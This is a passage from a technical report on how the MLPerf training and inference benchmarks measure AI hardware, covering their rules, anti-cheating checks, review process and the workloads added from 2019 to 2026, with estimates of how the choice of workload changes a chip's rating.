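Entrants also have to adjust hyperparameters, which are training settings such as batch size and learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). A cluster of a thousand chips needs larger batches than a single server, and larger batches need a different learning rate. An unlimited search for the best settings would favour companies with spare chips, so the rules list which settings entrants may change and how. After the deadline, an entrant may also copy a competitor's settings and resubmit, if it changes nothing else. Several entries in the first two rounds improved this way, and some copied settings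 worked even on a different kind of chip.

In 2021 MLPerf added reference convergence points, which record how many epochs the reference model needs. Dell Technologies says they are meant to prevent entries from converging faster than the reference. According to MLCommons, if an entry needs fewer epochs than the reference run with the same hyperparameters, its time is scaled up in proportion to the difference. If the reference takes 40 epochs and the entry takes 36, the entry's time goes up by a ninth. The entrant keeps any gain from processing each epoch faster but loses the gain from needing fewer epochs.

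Time to train measures a whole system, so it does not directly rate a chip. Kanter warns against comparing per-chip performance between a system with 8 processors and one with 4,000, because larger systems spend more time on communication and their larger batches need more computation. A chip rating based on these results would have to hold the number of chips constant.

### Measuring inference

For inference, MLPerf supplies a load generator, a program that sends requests to the system and times the replies in four scenarios. The single-stream scenario imitates use on a phone. It sends each request after the previous one is answered, and the score is the 90th-percentile delay. The server scenario imitates a translation website. Requests arrive at random moments, and the score is the number per second that the system can handle within a delay limit. The offline scenario imitates sorting a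 photo album. All the inputs are available at once, and the score is throughput. The multistream scenario imitates the cameras on a car by sending several inputs together at fixed intervals.

In the first round the server limits ranged from 10 milliseconds for the small vision models to 250 for translation. At most 1 per cent of vision requests, or 3 per cent of translation requests, could exceed them. To check such a limit reliably the load generator needs many requests:

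number of requests = z² × p × (1 − p) / margin², where margin = (1 − p) / 20

Here p is the share of requests that must meet the limit, and z is 2.576, the standard value for 99 per cent confidence. For p = 0.99 the formula gives 262,742 requests, which MLPerf rounds up to 270,336.

A delay limit lowers throughput because the system cannot wait to collect a large batch. Reddi and colleagues compared 11 systems in the server scenario, which has a delay limit, and the offline scenario, which does not. Server throughput was 39 to 55 per cent lower than offline throughput on GNMT, and 3 to 35 per cent lower on ResNet-50. The choice of scenario can therefore change a chip's rating by a third or more, even when the model and data are the same.

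The same round also showed why counting operations can't replace measuring speed. SSD-ResNet-34 needs 175 times as many operations per image as SSD-MobileNet, but ten systems that ran both were only 50 to 60 times slower on SSD-ResNet-34.

Entrants may convert the model's weights to a shorter number format, a step called quantization, if the answers remain accurate enough. Entries generally had to reach 99 per cent of the accuracy of the 32-bit reference model. ResNet-50 scores 76.46 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic, so an entry had to reach 75.70. The small MobileNet classifier lost more accuracy under quantization, and the designers lowered its requirement to 98 per cent. MLPerf's later rules include two versions of some workloads, such as the language model BERT, with targets of 99 and 99.9 per cent. These targets affect ratings because the faster 8-bit formats are harder to use under the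 stricter one.

The designers gave up some realism to make results comparable. They banned retraining the model and pruning its weights, though they admitted that real deployments may do both. Google Translate reuses its stored answer for "I love you", but the designers banned this too because the test data sets are so small that a large system could store every answer.

MLPerf also forbids entrants from exploiting knowledge of the test, and it has checks for this. One check changes the random seed that determines the order of requests. Another replaces the data set. A third compares speed on repeated and unrepeated inputs, since a system that stores answers runs faster on the repeats. These checks work like Glaeser's near-copies of eqntott, but they vary only the inputs and their order, not the model, so they would not detect software that is fast only on that model.

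### Divisions, review and audits

MLPerf accepts results in two divisions. In the closed division, everyone runs a model mathematically equivalent to the reference, so results are comparable across chips. In the open division, entrants may change the model, so results show what a clever design can achieve but are little help in comparing chips. The first inference round published 166 closed results and 429 open ones. MLPerf also labels each system by availability. An "available" system must be one that customers can buy or rent, and its software must be a supported release, which discourages software written only for the benchmark.

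Under MLPerf's rules, competitors have a week to review each other's entries and file objections, followed by two weeks for rulings and corrections. The review committee first seeks "grudging consensus". If that fails, the entrants vote, with one vote per organisation, and a company may vote on objections to its own entry. The rules describe this as a "balance of interests", since its competitors vote too. Two-thirds of the entrants can exclude an entry as deceptive. The deliberations are confidential, so outsiders see the accepted code and results but not the arguments over them.

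Reddi and colleagues found about 40 problems in some 180 closed entries, and review removed errors such as missed accuracy targets, missed latency limits and misread rules. Automatic checkers caught many of the problems, and only about three engineers had to check the entries by hand.

MLPerf can also audit an entry, a step SPEC's process lacks. Its audit guidelines call for sessions of at least four hours. The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and either connects to the entrant's machine remotely or tells the entrant which commands to type. The machine stays with the entrant, so the auditor relies on the entrant to connect the right one.

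### Why MLPerf has no overall score

SPEC combines its programs into one geometric mean, but MLPerf reports each workload separately. Mattson and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that an overall score needs a weight for each workload, and no set of weights suits every user. The second is that MLPerf, unlike SPEC CPU, lets entrants skip workloads, because some chips serve only certain applications. In the first inference round, the closed division received 20 results for ResNet-50 in the offline scenario. If 20 systems had each entered all 20 combinations of model and scenario, the division would have received 400 results instead of 166.

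Because of this decision, MLPerf does not need agreement on how much weight each workload gets. The parties to a treaty that gives each chip a single rating would have to agree on weights and require a result on every weighted workload.

### Revisions to the end of 2022

| Training round | Added or changed | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| v0.6, 2019 | Higher quality targets for three workloads | NCF (recommendation) |
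| v0.7, July 2020 | BERT (language), DLRM (recommendation), full-size Go board | None |
| v1.0, June 2021 | RNN-T (speech), 3D U-Net (medical images) | GNMT and Transformer (translation) |
| v2.0, June 2022 | RetinaNet (object detection) | SSD |

The six workloads that NVIDIA reported for v0.6 did not include NCF, the recommendation workload. Mattson and colleagues say that NCF's data set was small enough to stay in memory, so it did not load the memory system as real recommenders do. Dhrystone had the same fault. Recommenders hold a row of numbers for every user and item in large "embedding tables", and the data set determines both the size of the tables and the pattern of lookups. The designers had planned to replace NCF's data set, MovieLens, with artificial data, but in v0.7 they used real advertising records from the company Criteo. According to MLCommons, these records cover four billion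 interactions over 24 days, around 200 times the 20 million ratings in MovieLens. DLRM, the new recommendation workload, was the first that MLPerf developed with an advisory board of outside specialists.

By July 2020, some workloads had become too short. In the first round, one Nvidia DGX-1 server took 134.6 minutes to train ResNet-50. Synced's *MLPerf Training v0.7 Results Released* (2020) quoted Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, as saying "We need bigger benchmarks", because Google's much larger systems could train ResNet-50, BERT, the Transformer and SSD in under 30 seconds each. SPEC had also retired programs that had become too short.

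MLPerf dropped both translation models a year later. Kanter's announcement of the v1.0 results (2021) doesn't explain why. The Transformer was one of the four workloads on Dean's list, BERT already covered the same type of network, and RNN-T could take over GNMT's role because both are recurrent. These facts would justify the change but may not have been the reasons for it. MLCommons described RNN-T as commonly used for speech-to-text, and 3D U-Net, which finds kidney tumours in scans, as representative of many medical imaging tasks.

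RetinaNet replaced SSD in 2022. TechInsights' *Gaudi2 Makes Impressive MLPerf Debut* describes RetinaNet as more modern and complex, with a larger and more diverse set of training images. insideHPC's *MLPerf Results Highlight More Capable ML Training* (2022) lists its uses as collision avoidance for vehicles, robotics and retail analytics. These are nearly the same uses that SSD represented in 2018, so the change did not extend the suite to a new use.

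The inference suite changed in a similar way. Reddi and colleagues had left out speech, recommendation, Transformers and BERT for lack of time and resources. By v1.0, in 2021, the suite had added RNN-T, DLRM, BERT and 3D U-Net and dropped GNMT, and a separate mobile suite had taken over image classification on phones. Version 2.1, in 2022, added RetinaNet and an option to send requests over a network, which Dell Technologies calls closer to how real data centres work. BERT and RNN-T were still in both the training and inference suites at the end of 2022.

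MLPerf's rules limit how quickly the benchmark can change. They allow at most two new workloads per round, and the target is one or none. For training, the working group settles the subject of a new workload 26 weeks before the deadline and freezes the model 20 weeks before it. Results appear almost four weeks after the deadline, so the model is at least five and a half months old by then.

Software also changed the results from one round to the next. Between the first two training rounds, six months apart, the hardware stayed the same and most quality targets rose, yet the best 16-chip results were 1.3 times faster on average. Rule changes account for some of the speedup and better code for the rest. A chip's rating should therefore include the date of the result, even when the workload is fixed.

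### How much real AI work the suite covered

Reddi and colleagues cited the spread of submissions across models as evidence that their choice of workloads was representative. ResNet-50 drew just under three times as many closed-division results as GNMT, the least popular model, and they considered this a small gap. But vendors decide which workloads to enter, so the spread shows which ones they wanted to be seen running and is weak evidence of what their customers ran.

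In *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation* (2019), Gupta, Wu and colleagues reported that recommendation consumed a great deal of Facebook's data-centre computing but received little attention from researchers. That year MLPerf's training suite lost its only recommendation workload, and its inference suite started without one. The Facebook engineers also found that recommendation models differ enough to need different optimisations, so a single model such as DLRM represents only some of them. Carole-Jean Wu, one of the engineers, later chaired the advisory board for DLRM.

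*TPU v4* (2023) shows how fast Google's workloads changed. Transformers, introduced in a 2017 paper, made up over 20 per cent of the work on TPU v3 chips two years later. BERT, released in 2018, passed 25 per cent of the work on TPU v4 within two years. Large language models made up over 30 per cent two years after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Meanwhile, the share of recurrent networks fell.

MLPerf kept up with earlier changes in workloads, including a Transformer from its first round and adding BERT in July 2020, less than two years after the BERT paper. It was slower to add large language models. In 2022 they already took up nearly a third of Google's production work on TPU v4, but neither suite had one, and MLPerf added them only in 2023. *MLPerf Power* (2024) attributes the addition to growing interest. Google's figures cover one company's work on its own chips, and Google was a founding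 member of MLPerf, so they are not an independent survey of the industry. They do show that MLPerf's tests left out a large part of one member's work.

MLPerf had scheduled the results of its last training round of 2022 for 9 November, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The suites' main language workload was BERT, which fills in missing words in training and answers questions about a given passage in inference. This work resembles a chatbot's prefill stage, but the suites had no workload for the decode stage. The server scenario limited the delay for a complete answer, with no separate limits for the first token and each later one. The suites also lacked long prompts and mixture-of-experts models.

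The vision workloads could not make up for this, because they load a chip differently. ResNet-50 applies each of its 25.6 million weights at many points of the image, so it performs 8.2 billion operations, or 320 per weight. With 16-bit weights, that is 160 operations per byte of weights for a single image, compared with 1 for decoding a single request. The true figure is lower because intermediate results also pass through memory, but larger batches raise it. DLRM did test memory, but mainly through scattered lookups in its embedding tables, whereas decode reads weights and cache in long runs. A rating based mostly on the image workloads would therefore have put the H20 well behind the H100 and would not have reflected its strength at decode.

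## Language models enter the suite, 2023 to 2025

MLPerf added a large language model to its training suite in June 2023 and another to its inference suite that September. By the end of 2025 it had replaced both models, and the largest model in the inference suite had over a hundred times as many weights as the one added in 2023.

| Round | Results | New workloads | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training v3.0 | June 2023 | GPT-3 175B, DLRM-DCNv2 | DLRM |
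| Inference v3.1 | September 2023 | GPT-J, DLRM-DCNv2 | DLRM |
| Training v3.1 | November 2023 | Stable Diffusion v2 | – |
| Inference v4.0 | March 2024 | Llama 2 70B, Stable Diffusion XL | – |
| Training v4.0 | June 2024 | Llama 2 70B LoRA, graph network | – |
| Inference v4.1 | August 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B | – |
| Inference v5.0 | April 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 2 70B Interactive, R-GAT, PointPainting | – |
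| Training v5.0 | June 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-3 175B |
| Inference v5.1 | September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 8B, Whisper | GPT-J, RNN-T |
| Training v5.1 | November 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Flux.1 | BERT, Stable Diffusion v2 |

Some additions serve fields other than language. Stable Diffusion and Flux.1 generate images from text, and DLRM-DCNv2 is an updated recommendation model. R-GAT works on graphs of connected items, and PointPainting combines camera and lidar data. AIwire (2025) links R-GAT to fraud detection and drug discovery, and PointPainting to self-driving vehicles. Most of the new demands on hardware came from the language models.

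### GPT-3 and the shortened pretraining run

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. MLPerf based its pretraining test on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. The usual training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, for the weight, its gradient (how the error changes with that weight) and running averages of past gradients. GPT-3 therefore needs 2.8 TB of memory, or at least 35 H100s, without counting intermediate results. BERT and ResNet-50 fit on one chip, so each chip in a cluster can hold a full copy and exchange only gradients with the others. With GPT-3, the chips also have to exchange intermediate results within every step, so the links between them matter much more.

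According to IEEE Spectrum, a complete run could take weeks and cost millions of dollars. To shorten it, an MLPerf task force trained the model part of the way from random weights and saved the result, called a checkpoint. Each entrant loads the checkpoint and continues training on C4, a public collection of cleaned web text. The clock stops when the model's error on held-out text falls to a fixed target. The error measure is log perplexity:

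log perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

N is the number of held-out tokens, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value falls as the predictions improve.

Kanter (2023), in *Congratulations to Tiny and Training on new benchmarks and results!*, put the GPT-3 test at about 0.3 per cent of the model's full training, or some 1.3 billion tokens. Developing the test took more computation than training the original GPT-3 once. In the first round, a cluster of more than 3,500 H100s finished the test in under 11 minutes, according to CoreWeave's *MLPerf Results*. At that speed, full training would take about two and a half days on the same cluster, or 17 days on 512 of its chips if speed fell in proportion to the number of chips.

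The slice of a training run is a fair test of arithmetic speed, because each step of training a dense model uses the same operations throughout the run. It does not test reliability, which matters more in a full run. A full run uses about 300 times as many chip-hours, so the operator should expect about 300 times as many hardware failures, each of which can stop the whole cluster until it reloads a checkpoint. The slice may also be too short to show the harm a low-precision number format does to training, so an entrant could finish faster by using a format that developers would not trust for a full run.

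In November 2023, the best GPT-3 result was 2.8 times faster than in June (MLCommons, 2023). The largest system in that round had over 10,000 accelerators, nearly three times as many as the June cluster, so much of the gain may have come from adding chips. GPT-3 matched the largest single jobs that AI clusters ran, which a limit on training would most need to count. But its cost kept participation low, with only eleven submissions in the November round.

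### From samples to tokens

GPT-J, the first language model in the inference suite, has 6 billion weights, which take 12 GB in a 16-bit format and fit on one chip. Entrants used it to summarise CNN news articles, and the best systems handled more than 100 articles a second, according to IEEE Spectrum. MLCommons counted 15 submitters. The model writes its summaries token by token, so decode speed now affected an MLPerf score, but the model was so small and the texts so short that the test needed little memory capacity. MLCommons had also planned a GPT-3 inference test for the same round but postponed it because of technical difficulties.

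For the next inference round, a task force chose Meta's Llama 2 70B after comparing it with GPT-3, BLOOMZ and two Falcon models. MLCommons attributes the choice to the model's licence, ease of deployment, popularity among developers and the quality of its answers. The model's 16-bit weights do not fit on one H100, so an operator must either split the model across several chips or reduce the weights to 8 bits.

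Earlier inference tests counted samples per second. That works for photographs of one size, but one answer from a language model may have 20 tokens and the next 1,000. The task force therefore chose to measure throughput in tokens per second. XPU.pub's *MLPerf Reveals Blackwell Gains, Untether's Power Efficiency* (2024) lists this change for GPT-J and Llama 2 among the updates in v4.1.

When performance is measured in tokens, a system can raise its score by giving longer answers, which spread the work of prefill over more counted tokens. MLPerf requires the average answer to be within 10 per cent of 294.45 tokens. The text must also score at least 99 or 99.9 per cent of the reference model's result on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. Other checks compare the number of tokens the system generated with the number it reported.

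Answers of such different lengths also made a single limit on total delay unsuitable for the server scenario, so the task force set a limit for each stage. Time to first token, which includes prefill and any wait before it, could be at most 2 seconds. Time per output token, the pace of decode, could be at most 200 milliseconds, which the task force equated with an average reading speed of 240 words a minute. Meeting both limits at once is harder than meeting either alone, because starting prefill for a new prompt can delay answers the chip is already decoding. A larger decode batch raises throughput but slows each step.

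The Llama 2 70B test used single questions from Open Orca, a public dataset, with at most 1,024 tokens in the prompt and 1,024 in the answer. Answering questions was a common use in 2024, but people also ask follow-up questions, which lengthen the context. The task force considered including such conversations but rejected them because they were hard to score and time. Llama 2 70B needs as much KV cache per token as Llama-3-70B, so even the longest permitted request takes only 0.67 GB. The test therefore did not measure most of the memory traffic of long chats or the benefit of keeping a user's cache between turns.

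### Fine-tuning and expert routing

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a narrower job with a smaller set of examples. It joined the training suite in June 2024, as announced in MLCommons' *New MLPerf Training Benchmark Results Highlight Hardware and Software Innovations*. Entrants train Llama 2 70B to summarise US government reports with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

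W′ = W + B × A

Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, B has 16 columns, and A has 16 rows. Training adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million. The chips store gradients and running averages only for those numbers, so the job fits in one server of eight accelerators. Full fine-tuning, at 16 bytes per weight, would need 1.1 TB of memory, but eight H100s have 640 GB.

LoRA was popular, and its low cost let smaller companies take part. MLCommons reports 30 submissions in the first round. The task force tried several context lengths and chose 8,192 tokens, the longest that fit in an eight-accelerator system. The choice therefore depended on available memory, and a survey of users might have led to a different length.

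Meta released Llama 3 70B after the task force had chosen its model. MLCommons argued that the two models shared most of their layers, so the time per training step would be similar. This is a good argument, and it suggests that a reference model need not be the newest as long as its successors share its design. The task force also considered reinforcement learning from human feedback, but preferred LoRA because it was simpler and needed less compute. That left a gap, which grew once developers began to train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. Much of that training is decode, which none of the training workloads added between 2023 and 2025 includes.

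In August 2024, Mixtral 8x7B became MLPerf's first mixture-of-experts workload. Each layer has eight experts, and each token uses two. MLCommons says the task force chose it over DBRX, Grok and the larger Mixtral 8x22B because it was widely deployed and could run on many kinds of processor. Entrants run 15,000 samples, divided equally between general questions, school mathematics and programming, which is closer to real traffic than a single task. But the task force kept only programming languages that Mixtral handled well, because a loss of accuracy is hard to detect where the model already performs poorly.

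Mixtral is a relatively undemanding test of expert routing. In a batch of 64 tokens, each expert processes 16 on average, which gives about 16 operations per byte of 16-bit weights, compared with only 2.3 for the 256-expert model in Liu's example. Mixtral's roughly 47 billion weights also fit on one 80 GB chip in an 8-bit format. Entrants could therefore avoid spreading the experts over several chips and sending tokens between them, which is a large part of the work in bigger models of this kind. The first round attracted eight submissions.

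### Longer prompts and tighter limits

Llama 3.1 405B joined the inference suite in April 2025. Its weights take 810 GB in a 16-bit format, more than a server with eight H100s can hold. The task force chose it partly for its context window of 128,000 tokens. MLCommons says the dataset is meant to test how models handle long documents. The tasks include summarising government reports and finding facts in long, cluttered texts. The average prompt has 9,400 tokens and the average answer 680. The latency limits are 6 seconds for the first token and 175 milliseconds for each later one.

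On average, 93 per cent of a request's tokens are in the prompt, so the test depends heavily on prefill and therefore on peak throughput. With 8-bit weights, a server of eight H20s would need at least 3.2 seconds to read an average prompt, according to the roofline bound. A prompt of about 17,500 tokens would exceed the 6-second limit even on an idle server. If more than 1 per cent of prompts were that long, the H20s would have no valid server score at any request rate, because only 1 per cent of requests may miss the limit. They could still finish the same work offline. A delay limit can therefore exclude a chip that would receive a low rating if only throughput counted.

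The test suits companies that summarise reports or search documents. It is less suited to work on whole code bases or long agent sessions, because the average prompt fills only 7 per cent of the model's context window.

In the same round, MLPerf added an interactive version of the Llama 2 70B test. The model and questions stayed the same, but the latency limits fell to 450 milliseconds for the first token and 40 milliseconds for each later one. MLCommons based these limits on research, user surveys and performance data from services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity AI in late 2024. These sources suggested that users needed a median of 20 to 50 tokens per second, and the 40-millisecond limit works out to 25 tokens per second.

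By September 2025 the original 2024 delay limits had little effect on the fastest systems. NVIDIA lists its best Llama 2 70B results as 13,015 tokens per second per GPU offline, 12,701 in the server scenario and 7,856 in the interactive one. These results may come from different systems, but they suggest that the 2024 server limits reduced throughput by about 2 per cent and the newer interactive limits by about 40 per cent. A reference workload can therefore become outdated because of its delay limits alone. Llama 2 70B was still the most popular inference test that month, used by 24 of the 27 submitters, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025).

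### Two Llama models for pretraining

GPT-3 was in the training suite for two years. Newer models used different methods for attention and for encoding the position of each word, so in June 2025 MLPerf replaced it with Llama 3.1 405B, which MLCommons (2025) called representative of current large language models. The change raised the context length from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

The task force first tried the method it had used for GPT-3. It trained the model on 32 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint, but runs that continued from there varied too much to compare. MLCommons attributes this to instability early in training. The task force then switched to Meta's finished model. That model would learn nothing new from C4, so the task force gave it something to learn by replacing its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with the one from Mixtral 8x22B, which has a vocabulary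 of 32,000 tokens instead of 128,000. Entrants continue training until the model reaches the target log perplexity. They run the test three times and report the median. The rules fix nearly all the training settings because searching for the best ones would be too expensive.

No developer would pretrain a model this way, though the odd starting point hardly affects the speed of each step, and the smaller vocabulary removes less than 1 per cent of the arithmetic. The lack of long contexts is more serious. With 8,192 tokens, comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers adds only about 4 per cent to the arithmetic that the weights require, but with 128,000 it would add about 65 per cent, so a developer who trains on very long texts runs a noticeably different workload.

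NVIDIA reports that 512 Hopper GPUs, the H100's generation, took 269 minutes to complete the test, and 512 of its newer Blackwell GPUs took 121. The Blackwell GPUs were therefore 2.2 times as fast, close to the compute-bound rating of 2.28 for the Blackwell-generation B200 based on specification sheets. The first round could not compare NVIDIA with its competitors because every result came from NVIDIA chips. Each submission needed at least 256 GPUs, which kept out companies without a large cluster.

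Partly for this reason, MLPerf added a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in November 2025. It replaced BERT, which had been in the suite since 2020. The new test runs on a single server. Entrants start from random weights and train on part of C4 until the loss reaches 3.3, which means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 27. MLCommons considers the 8B model a good proxy for larger ones because it has the same design. That is true of the arithmetic within a chip but not of the traffic between chips, since a model that fits on one or a few chips needs much less communication.

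The November round also updated the image generation benchmark to Flux.1, a Transformer with 11.9 billion parameters. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) explains that image models had grown about tenfold since 2023 and had adopted Transformers.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the other additions to Inference v5.1

The September 2025 inference round made two straightforward replacements. Llama 3.1 8B replaced GPT-J, and the test still uses the same news articles. The new model accepts 128,000 tokens where GPT-J accepted 2,048, but the test does not use the extra capacity. The new latency limits are a bigger change. In the interactive scenario, a system has half a second to produce the first token and must then produce 33 tokens per second for each user. Whisper, a Transformer for speech recognition, replaced the recurrent network RNN-T. NVIDIA gives only an offline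 result for Whisper, which is more relevant to transcribing recordings than to live captioning.

DeepSeek-R1 changed the suite more. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this open-weight reasoning model in January 2025, eight months before the results. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The weights take up 671 GB in DeepSeek's own 8-bit format, so the model needs at least nine H100s, and its experts have to be split across chips.

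MLCommons describes how the task force drew its questions from five public datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, 1983 to 2024 | Competition mathematics for high schools | Exact answer |
| MATH500 | 500 mathematics problems | Exact answer |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | Exact choice |
| MMLU-Pro | Expert questions across many subjects | Exact choice |
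| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Code that passes the tests |

The average prompt has 800 tokens and the average output 3,880, with a maximum of 20,000. Most of the output consists of reasoning tokens. MLPerf counts these toward throughput but checks only the final answer for accuracy. Overall accuracy must reach 99 per cent of what the reference model achieves with 8-bit numbers.

In the server scenario, 99 per cent of requests must meet limits of 2 seconds for the first token and 80 milliseconds for each later one. The first token usually begins the model's reasoning, which comes before the answer. At 80 milliseconds per token, an output of average length takes over five minutes and one of maximum length takes 27 minutes. The 80-millisecond limit is close to the 70 milliseconds per token that Ant Group promised for a slower tier of its DeepSeek-R1 service. MLCommons (2026) later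 added an interactive scenario with the same questions.

NVIDIA published results for three of its systems and calculated speed per GPU by dividing each system's throughput by its number of chips. MLCommons did not verify the Hopper figures.

| System | Offline, tokens/s per GPU | Server, tokens/s per GPU | Offline, H200 = 1 | Server, H200 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200 (Hopper), unverified | 1,253 | 556 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
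| 72 GB200 (Blackwell) | 4,024 | 2,327 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 72 GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 5,842 | 2,907 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

The GB200's advantage over Hopper is 3.2 to 4.2 times here, compared with 2.2 times in pretraining. Part of the difference comes from number formats. NVIDIA converted most of the weights to NVFP4, a 4-bit format that Blackwell supports in hardware and Hopper does not. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the bytes that decode must fetch, and the accuracy rule allowed the change because the answers remained good enough. Fast links also connect 72 GPUs in the Blackwell systems, compared with eight in the Hopper server, which helps when tokens travel between experts on different chips. These figures are therefore ratings of whole systems with their software, rather than of the chips alone. The choice of the Hopper baseline deserves particular caution because NVIDIA had an interest in a large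 gain and no competitor reviewed that number.

The test captured the demands of reasoning models well, with long outputs, many experts and a model too large for one chip, but it was less representative of how these models are used. Its exam and competition questions are short and self-contained, whereas a programmer may give a model thousands of lines of code, and an agent repeatedly stops to call other software. The 20,000-token maximum also excludes the longest reasoning.

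The H20 would rate very differently on the two large language models that joined the inference suite in 2025. With a batch of 64 requests, 8-bit weights and each test's average prompt and output lengths, the roofline bound puts the H20 at about 0.2 times the H100's rating on Llama 3.1 405B, where prefill takes most of the time, and about 1.2 times on DeepSeek-R1, where decode takes most of the time. Much larger batches would lower the DeepSeek-R1 figure, because the H20 becomes compute-bound at a smaller batch size than the H100.

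## Mixture-of-experts training, long context and agents in 2026

In 2026 MLPerf revised its training and inference suites twice each and launched a third suite, Endpoints, for language models that customers reach over a network. The new workloads include large mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning for a language model, and agents. An agent completes a task in many steps and calls other software between steps, for example to search files or run a program's tests.

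| Round | Results | New or updated workloads |
|---|---|---|
| Inference v6.0 | 1 April | GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek-R1 interactive, Qwen3-VL (images and text), Wan 2.2 (video), DLRMv3 (recommendation), YOLOv11 (object detection) |
| Training v6.0 | 16 June | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS 20B |
| Inference v6.1 | 16 September | Document retrieval pipeline, coding agent on small machines |
| Endpoints v1.0 | 9 November | Coding and business agents |
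| Training v6.1 | 16 November | Qwen3.5-397B (reinforcement learning), DLRMv4-HSTU (recommendation) |

### The April inference round

Five of the eleven data-centre tests in Inference v6.0 were new or updated, which MLCommons (2026) called the suite's most significant revision to date. Some of the additions extended the suite beyond text. Qwen3-VL, a model that reads both images and text, turns product listings from the shopping platform Shopify into structured records. Wan 2.2 generates video from a written description. DLRMv3 is the suite's first recommendation test to treat a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats words.

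Such tests would be hard to merge into one score. NVIDIA reports 104,637 samples per second for DLRMv3 but 0.059 for Wan 2.2, or one video every 17 seconds. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* notes that results were also only partly comparable across vendors, because NVIDIA, AMD and Intel entered different models, scenarios and system sizes.

The DeepSeek-R1 test kept its questions but gained an interactive scenario, in which 99 per cent of requests must receive the first token within 1.5 seconds and later tokens every 15 milliseconds. At these limits, an output of average length takes about a minute, compared with more than five minutes in the server scenario.

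To make the new limits attainable, MLPerf allowed speculative decoding for the first time. Entrants must use the drafting component that DeepSeek published with the model, must draft three tokens at a time, and may not retrain it. If the full model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and discards everything after the first rejection, one pass produces on average

1 + a + a² + a³ tokens

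That is 2.95 tokens for a = 0.8 and 2.18 for a = 0.6. The score therefore depends on both the chip and how predictable the text is, and competition mathematics may be more or less predictable than a customer's requests.

NVIDIA's best DeepSeek-R1 result was 1,555,110 tokens per second in the server scenario and 250,634 in the interactive one, a drop of 84 per cent. The two figures may come from different systems, so the interactive scenario's tighter limit could reduce throughput by less than this on a single system.

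### What the GPT-OSS speed figure represents

GPT-OSS 120B is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It has 117 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. Users can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. MLCommons used this setting to measure speed and accuracy on different data, which was new to the inference suite.

| | Speed run | Accuracy run |
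|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise health articles from PubMed | Competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming |
| Reasoning effort | Low | High |
| Average length | 5,000 tokens in, 1,250 out | Not stated |
| Maximum output | 10,240 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Requirement | Delay limits in the server and interactive scenarios | 82.92, 74.95 and 84.68 per cent correct |

The split is useful because a chip that runs the model in a low-precision number format may still write an acceptable summary but is likely to score lower on hard mathematics. Hard questions are also a poor speed test for a service whose customers mostly send easy ones. MLCommons says the summaries represent routine, low-effort requests, and it added checks that the fast configuration still answers science questions correctly.

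The speed figure thus represents a service that summarizes documents several pages long, one at a time, with little reasoning. Companies run such services, but MLCommons introduces GPT-OSS 120B as a model that excels at mathematics, science and coding, and a reader could easily mistake the published tokens per second for its speed at those tasks.

The roofline bound gives a rough estimate of the error. In the summaries, 80 per cent of the tokens are in the prompt, so prefill matters. With 64 requests served at once, 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic and a 16-bit KV cache, an H100 needs at least 0.05 seconds of prefill and 0.39 seconds of decode per summary, and an H20 needs at least 0.34 and 0.33. The H20 rates about 0.66 relative to the H100. If the prompt is instead a 300-token question and the model writes 15,000 tokens of reasoning, decode takes nearly all the time on both chips, and the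 H20 rates about 1.19. The second rating is 1.8 times the first, although the model, weights and batch size are the same. Larger batches would widen the gap because they spread the time spent fetching weights in decode over more requests but don't speed up prefill.

The delay limits also fit the summaries badly. The interactive scenario requires a token every 15 milliseconds, 13 times the reading pace that MLPerf assumed when it set its first limits for Llama 2. Nobody reads a summary that fast. That speed helps when a person has to wait for a long chain of reasoning to finish or when another program uses the output, but the low-effort summaries contain little reasoning.

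A second speed run at high effort would fix most of this, but it would take far more computer time because each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long.

### Sparse models in pretraining

Shriya Rishab, who co-chairs the training group at MLCommons, said that all the major new generative models of the previous two years were sparse, meaning that each token uses only part of the model (MLCommons, 2026). Mixture-of-experts is the usual form. Yet until June 2026 every language model in MLPerf's training suite was dense. If Rishab is right, the suite's language models were about two years behind the designs leading developers were using.

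DeepSeek-V3, the larger of the two models added in June, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token. Training takes about six operations for each weight in use, so DeepSeek-V3 needs 222 billion operations per token, about one eleventh of the 2,430 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. But at 16 bytes per weight, it needs 10.7 TB of memory, about two-thirds more than the 6.5 TB for the Llama model.

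This does not make training memory-bound in the way that decode is, because each expert still processes many tokens per fetch of its weights. If a batch contains 100,000 tokens and each one goes to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, an expert processes about 3,100 tokens per fetch. But the experts are on different chips, so at every layer the chips must send each token's intermediate results to its experts and collect the outputs, with far less arithmetic to do while they wait than in a dense model. NVIDIA credits part of its June result to network tuning that overlapped this exchange with the arithmetic. A rating based on DeepSeek-V3 will therefore reward fast links more than one based on Llama 3.1 405B does.

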